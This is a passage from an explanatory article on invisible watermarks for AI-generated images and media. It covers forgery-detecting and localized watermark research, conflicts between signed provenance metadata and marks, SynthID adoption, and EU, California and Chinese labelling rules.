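where *F*(*a*) is the share of ordinary noise values with a size below *a*. A size larger than 90% of the others becomes one larger than only 10% of them. The flipped sizes follow the same distribution as the originals, and a secret random string scrambles the summary beforehand, so the noise still looks ordinary.

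The detector recovers the stored summary and compares it with a fresh summary of the picture being checked. If they match, it accepts the picture as marked. If the mark is present but the stored summary describes something else, it reports a forgery, and the owner can use the payload to identify which original picture the forger used. The detector has a separate verdict, "unverified", for genuine pictures whose summary has become unreadable through heavy processing. An ordinary detector would either accept the forgery or reject it as unmarked, and the owner would not learn of the attempt in either case.

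Wang and colleagues tested Tripwire-WM against a forger who had the company's own generator but not its keys. It accepted none of the forgeries that put a mark on an existing picture, and at most 1.8% of those that generated new content. An earlier defence, SemBind, accepted up to 55.0% and 46.2%, respectively. Tripwire-WM still accepted at least 99% of genuine marked pictures, with a false positive rate of one in a million.

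Generation takes about twice as long, however, and the company has to keep the summarising network secret. Unlike the key, that network has no mathematical guarantee protecting it. The summary is also coarse, because Wang and colleagues trained the network to give similar summaries to different pictures made from the same prompt. In their calibration, 1.4% of unrelated pairs also matched. A forger who altered only a face or the wording on a sign might therefore pass the check. An honest user who turned a marked summer scene into a winter one might set off an alert.

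A company can instead check its own records. Gowal and colleagues describe a combined test in which a picture counts as genuine only if it has the right payload and matches a stored fingerprint of something the company generated. A mark copied onto an unrelated photograph would fail the second part. But if each comparison had a one in a billion chance of a false match, a search through ten billion fingerprints would produce about ten false matches. Deleting old fingerprints reduces these errors, but then genuine older pictures fail the test. A forgery that closely resembles a real output, such as the street scene with the added weapon, could still match.

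### A photograph with one changed region

Many AI-edited pictures are ordinary photographs in which a model has replaced one object or a face. Google's site reports which segments of a video or recording carry a mark, but for an image it reports only whether a mark is present. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* why a single yes-or-no answer works badly for such a picture. If a small marked area triggers a positive result, the detector labels an artist's whole work as AI-made because of a minor retouch. If it doesn't, people can escape detection by pasting the marked part into a larger unmarked picture.

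The decoder in the watermarking system WAM returns 33 numbers for each pixel, one scoring whether the pixel is marked and one for each of the 32 payload bits. It learns to find the mark's edges much as AudioSeal does in sound. To read a single payload, the decoder averages the bit values over the marked pixels. To read several, it groups marked pixels whose 32-bit strings are nearly identical and treats each group as a separate mark. It could then find both tools' marks in a picture assembled from the outputs of two AI tools.

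When only a tenth of a large photograph was marked, WAM detected the mark in 99.5% of pictures, compared with 48.5% for the best of five other systems. When a tenth of a 256-by-256-pixel picture was marked, WAM read about 31 of the 32 bits correctly on average. If errors were independent, it would recover all 32 bits only about 36% of the time.

Sander and colleagues also put five different payloads into separate areas, each a tenth of the picture. They scored how well the marks were located by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true marked regions divided by the total area the two cover. After mirroring and a contrast change, the average score was still over 85%, and the decoder read over 95% of the bits correctly in the areas it found. Adding JPEG compression to those two edits made the decoder fail. That is a serious limit for pictures from social media,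 where nearly every upload is compressed.

Small regions are also difficult to detect. In these tests, WAM classified a picture as marked only if more than 7% of its pixels were marked, so a replaced face that filled 3% of a photograph would not have been enough. When the mark covered 95% of a picture, the decoder tended to label all of it as marked, so an unmarked face pasted into an AI-made crowd could go unnoticed.

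The meaning of a map of marked pixels also depends on the editing tool. If the tool marks only the region it has changed, the map shows where the edit is, but if it marks the whole picture on export, the map can't locate the edit. A photographer could instead mark a complete original and later look for areas where the mark is missing. Older systems do this with a second, fragile mark that breaks wherever someone edits the picture. *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) argues for locating the robust mark itself, as WAM does, because the area found is then the same area that holds the payload.

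### When the mark and the metadata disagree

Content Credentials could in principle supply what a mark leaves out, such as which region someone edited and with what software. But a valid signature shows only that a particular key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, not that the record is true or complete.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, from March 2026, describes an experiment with 500 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion XL, marked with Pixel Seal and given signed records. One version of the record disclosed that AI had made the picture. The other described only an edit in a photo editor and left out the AI origin, which the C2PA standard allows. Both records had valid signatures, and the picture carried the same watermark in both cases.

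The public Content Credentials checking tool, which does not examine the pixels, displayed a picture as AI-generated with the first record and as human-edited with the second. It did warn that it did not recognise the issuer, because the researchers had signed the records with their own certificate. They say a certificate from a trusted company would remove the warning.

They then combined the two checks. The table sets out what each combination supports:

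| | No mark found | AI mark found |
|---|---|---|
| No valid record | Neither source gives any evidence | The mark is the only evidence of AI use |
| Valid record that discloses AI | The record stands alone, and the mark is absent or lost | The two agree |
| Valid record that does not mention AI | Consistent with an ordinary photograph, or with an AI picture whose mark is lost | The two conflict |

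The combined check correctly classified all 3,500 test pictures, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. This shows that the comparison is easy to make, but the perfect score is largely due to the test conditions. The researchers used one strong watermark with a known payload, and their edits were mild. Even the worst-affected picture kept 90% of its watermark bits, well above their threshold of 75%. They included no signed photographs from real cameras, so they did not test how often the check would cast doubt on honest work.

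They call a picture in the last cell an "authenticated fake", which overstates the evidence. A news photographer might remove a lamp post with an AI tool that adds a mark, then export the picture from software that records only "edited". The mark would be correct and the record incomplete, but the photograph would still show a real event. A conflict between the mark and the record is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove deceit.

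### Joining the three kinds of evidence

Metadata, watermarks and fingerprints fail in different ways, so one can still work when another fails. C2PA defines two ways to link a picture to its record. A *hard binding* is a hash of the file's exact bytes, and a *soft binding* is a looser link through a watermark or fingerprint. Saving the file in another format breaks the hard binding even if the picture looks the same, but a soft binding can survive and lead back to the record.

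Suppose a newsroom receives a screenshot with no metadata. If the picture has a watermark such as TrustMark, its payload can identify a record in a database. The newsroom retrieves the record, checks its signature, and reads who issued it and what edits it lists. It then compares the screenshot's fingerprint with the one stored alongside the record. If the fingerprints differ, someone may have copied the mark from another picture or edited this one heavily. Comparing the screenshot with one stored fingerprint instead of billions avoids most of the false matches that a full search would produce.

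This works only if a company has kept the record and lets outsiders look it up. With soft bindings, an attacker may also be able to craft a picture that matches someone else's record. And if a signed record is misleading, the newsroom will still retrieve it.

*Authenticated Contradictions* reports no known deployed system that settles a conflict between a record and a mark. It suggests that C2PA could require editing software to look for existing marks before signing a new record. This check would catch many omissions when the record is created, but the software would need access to every company's detector, which companies have security reasons to restrict.

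For now, people have to settle these conflicts with other evidence. According to The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026), Gemini first said that Google's AI had probably altered the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, then contradicted itself, and Google could not reproduce the first answer. The reporters could still show that the picture was doctored, because the Homeland Security Secretary had posted a version without tears less than an hour earlier, and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the scene, said she had not been crying. They could not establish whose software had altered it, because only Google's detector could read Google's mark.

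## Who uses learned watermarks, and what does the law require?

Google has put SynthID watermarks on more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, along with 240,000 years of audio, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone to check for AI-made media* (Constantin, 2026). The total for images and videos was just over 100 billion on 19 May, according to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026). If both round figures are close to the true totals, Google marked more than half a billion images and videos a day over the following 20 weeks.

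OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao also use SynthID, and Google says its detector will soon cover Apple. The voice company ElevenLabs adopted SynthID in May, but when Google's public site opened in early October, it did not list ElevenLabs among the companies it covers. OpenAI began watermarking ChatGPT's text the same week.

Meta marks pictures from Muse Image with its Content Seal watermark. Its researchers have also released the Video Seal, Pixel Seal and AudioSeal models for anyone to use. Adobe publishes the source code of TrustMark, and Microsoft researchers have published InvisMark. Publishing a watermark is not evidence that a company uses it in its own products.

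We also can't tell from Google's total what share of all AI-made pictures carry a mark. In 2025 Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues audited 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% of them. That percentage has probably risen, because the audit came before the legal deadlines in Europe and California and before OpenAI adopted SynthID.

### Speed and old marks

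Gowal and colleagues want marking to add less than 10% to the time it takes to generate a picture. If generation takes five seconds, the encoder has less than half a second, and it can't start until the picture is finished. With sound and video, a company can mark one part while the model generates the next. Speed also affects fidelity. An encoder that works at a higher resolution can make a fainter mark with the same robustness and payload, but they found that speed requirements ultimately determined the resolution.

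They also expect platforms eventually to check most of what people share, so reading a mark has to be fast too. To save computation, a platform could try a fast but less robust decoder first and use a slower one only when necessary. Public checking is still rare compared with marking. Google handles just over a million checks a day through Search, Gemini and Chrome, but marks several hundred times as many files. Unless platforms also scan uploads automatically, nobody checks most of these files for a mark.

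A company also has to keep old marks readable. It can retrain a decoder, but it can't change the marks in files that people have already downloaded. Rijo explains that the encoder therefore fixes the version of the watermark, while Google can keep updating the decoder to deal with new attacks. If Google changed the encoder substantially, it would need either a decoder that reads both versions or two decoders. Each extra decoder can add false alarms, so five decoders that each wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures could together flag up to 0.5%. A better encoder also protects only new pictures. If someone finds a reliable way to remove an old mark, every picture that carries it remains vulnerable unless a new decoder can compensate.

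### Who may query the detector?

A post-hoc mark lets one company use a single detector for all its models, but people still have to choose between several companies' checkers. This is true even of companies that share SynthID, as Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, points out:

| Checker | Whose watermarks it reads |
|---|---|
| Google's SynthID site | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow |
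| Gemini | Google |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI |
| Meta's checker | Meta (Muse Image) |

Google introduced its site in May 2025 for journalists, media professionals and researchers. Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account can now use it, and Google told Simons that there is no other way to log in.

Public access to the detector makes the mark much more useful, but it also helps adversaries. Someone trying to remove a mark can check whether an altered picture still triggers the detector, and a forger can check whether a fake mark works. An exact score helps them more than a yes-or-no result because it also shows partial progress. Accounts and daily limits slow this trial and error but don't prevent it.

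An open model helps adversaries much more. Anyone who has the decoder can query it without limit and calculate which tiny changes to a picture would most affect the decoder's output. In the AdvMark tests, adversaries who knew the decoder reduced one older system's accuracy almost to chance. Gowal and colleagues require SynthID to resist deliberate attacks only from people with limited information and computing power. They suggest limiting queries and giving trusted customers the encoder without the decoder.

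Secrecy makes a company's claims about its watermark hard to check. Kazempourradi and colleagues could measure false alarms in TrustMark and Pixel Seal because both are open, while outsiders have no comparable way to test SynthID. An open decoder also lets people check a private photograph without uploading it. A company can compromise by giving vetted researchers and fact-checkers more access than it gives the public.

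### What the EU requires

Under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, providers of AI systems that generate or alter images, sound, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made or AI-altered. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is "technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

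The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment the EU published nine days earlier according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Both groups now have to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets the article. Providers don't have to mark content generated before 2 August. Those that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

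The guidelines leave some AI output unmarked:

- Small corrections such as minor cropping, colour adjustment and blurring a face don't require a mark, but replacing a face does. An unmarked photograph may therefore have been through an AI editor quite legally.
- Source code and an agent's web requests are outside the rule. A provider worried by Lasso Security's results could therefore switch the watermark off for many tool calls.
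- The list of content types is exhaustive, so it does not cover protein structures of the kind that FoldMark marks.

The EU also does not require the mark to identify the user. According to the European Commission, Article 50(2) concerns how content was made, not who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator to mark content. A payload with a customer number therefore goes beyond the article's requirements and must comply with data protection law.

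### The code of practice

The AI Act doesn't require a watermark. Providers may use metadata, fingerprints, logs or other methods, as long as the combination meets the four requirements. The explicit demand for watermarks comes from the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which independent experts drafted and published on 10 June.

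Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission (2026) has judged it adequate, so companies can follow it to show that they comply, though this is not conclusive proof. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Adobe, Apple and Midjourney were not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply and, according to the guidelines, may receive more requests for information.

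Signatories must normally mark images, sound and video with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues chose this combination because they found that in most cases no single technique meets all four requirements. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens needs none. Fingerprinting is optional and not enough on its own.

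Each signatory must also provide a detector, normally for free. If it replaces the detector, the new one must still read old marks. A company that closes must hand its detector to the authorities. Users must be able to download a signed result with the time and a hash of the file. Such a record would have helped The Intercept, whose reporters received an answer from Gemini that Google could not reproduce.

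By 2 February 2027 signatories must also make it easier to find the right detector. They can query one another's detectors through a common interface, run a shared detector, add a "signpost" (an openly readable mark that identifies which detector to use), or propose something equivalent. An earlier draft would have made a publicly readable watermark compulsory for images, sound and video, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). A signpost hidden in the pixels changes the picture a little more, which leaves less room for the main watermark.

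As a compromise on access, the code lets signatories limit how often the public can query a detector, but requires them to give fact-checkers, journalists, independent researchers and others free, unlimited access. Google's daily limits therefore comply with the code only if these groups can get such access another way. Signatories must not keep copies of uploaded files, which could make it harder to notice someone submitting many slightly different versions of one picture. They may keep minimal traffic logs for security.

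In the longer term, the European Commission wants a standard detector that people can run on their own devices. This would help privacy and independent testing, but it would also give adversaries access to the decoder. The Commission wants the detector to be secure as well, but does not explain how a learned watermark's detector could be secure while running on users' devices. For now, the code allows detectors that run on a company's own servers, which avoids the problem.

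### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and sound, offer users a visible one, and supply a free public detector, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The act does not cover text, and it originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. Another law, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September and rewrote several of the duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

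Duties for large platforms, sites that host AI models and makers of recording devices follow in 2027 and 2028. The California State Assembly describes the wider plan as labelling AI-made content "fake", labelling much real content "real", and displaying both labels online. Labelling real content could help because a missing watermark is weak evidence that a photograph is real. A valid record from the camera would provide evidence that doesn't depend on a detector finding no watermark.

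China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* have applied since 1 September 2025. Providers must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and must also add a visible label to content that could mislead the public. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, so a screenshot of the content will not carry the compulsory hidden label.

### How robust is robust enough?

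None of the EU texts sets a minimum detection rate, a maximum false positive rate or a limit on how much a mark may change a picture. The European Commission defines robustness as accurate detection under varying conditions, including "both common alterations and adversarial attacks". A method counts as technically feasible if providers can implement it with existing technology. The test is objective, so a company can't call a method infeasible merely because it lacks the resources, although regulators may consider cost separately.

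Providers must keep up with the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. How demanding this standard is depends on which system a regulator takes as the example. If a regulator chose SynthID-O, the seven other systems in Google DeepMind's benchmark would fall well short. But the benchmark is Google's own, and only Google's partners can use SynthID-O.

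The code requires the watermark and metadata together to withstand compression, screenshots, mirroring, cropping, rotation, and printing followed by scanning, as far as this is technically feasible. For deliberate removal, copying and "regeneration", which includes AI redrawing, the detailed rules mainly require signatories to assess how well their methods resist. The code therefore groups AI redrawing with attacks, although people also do it for innocent reasons.

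But the code doesn't specify how much of a picture a crop may remove or how strong the compression may be. If Reuters repeated its cropping test today and Meta's checker failed as often as it did in July, it would be unclear from the code whether Meta had broken its commitment. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their systems against internal ones. Two companies could both report 99% detection after cropping, even if one trimmed the edges and the other removed half of each picture.

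The rules are even vaguer about fidelity, which is not among the Act's four requirements. The code calls for an "imperceptible" watermark but describes no test for this and lists no exception for pictures that are hard to mark invisibly. According to Rijo, Google leaves nearly uniform pictures and flat-coloured logos unmarked. Google would presumably have to justify this by the Act's allowance for the limitations of different kinds of content.

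California's original text was no more precise, requiring the hidden disclosure to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. China has a numerical rule, but it applies to the visible label. The national standard that accompanies China's measures requires the lettering on a picture to be at least 5% as high as the picture's shorter side.

A measurable standard for hidden marks would need a list of edits with their strengths, a single detection threshold, a maximum false positive rate and a test with human viewers. Developers would then train their systems for the listed edits. Good scores on those might not carry over to other edits, as StegaStamp's poor results after flips and large rotations suggest. Regulators could reduce this problem by keeping some of the edits secret and changing them regularly. The code encourages signatories to develop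 public benchmarks through a task force, which the European Commission planned to launch in September 2026.
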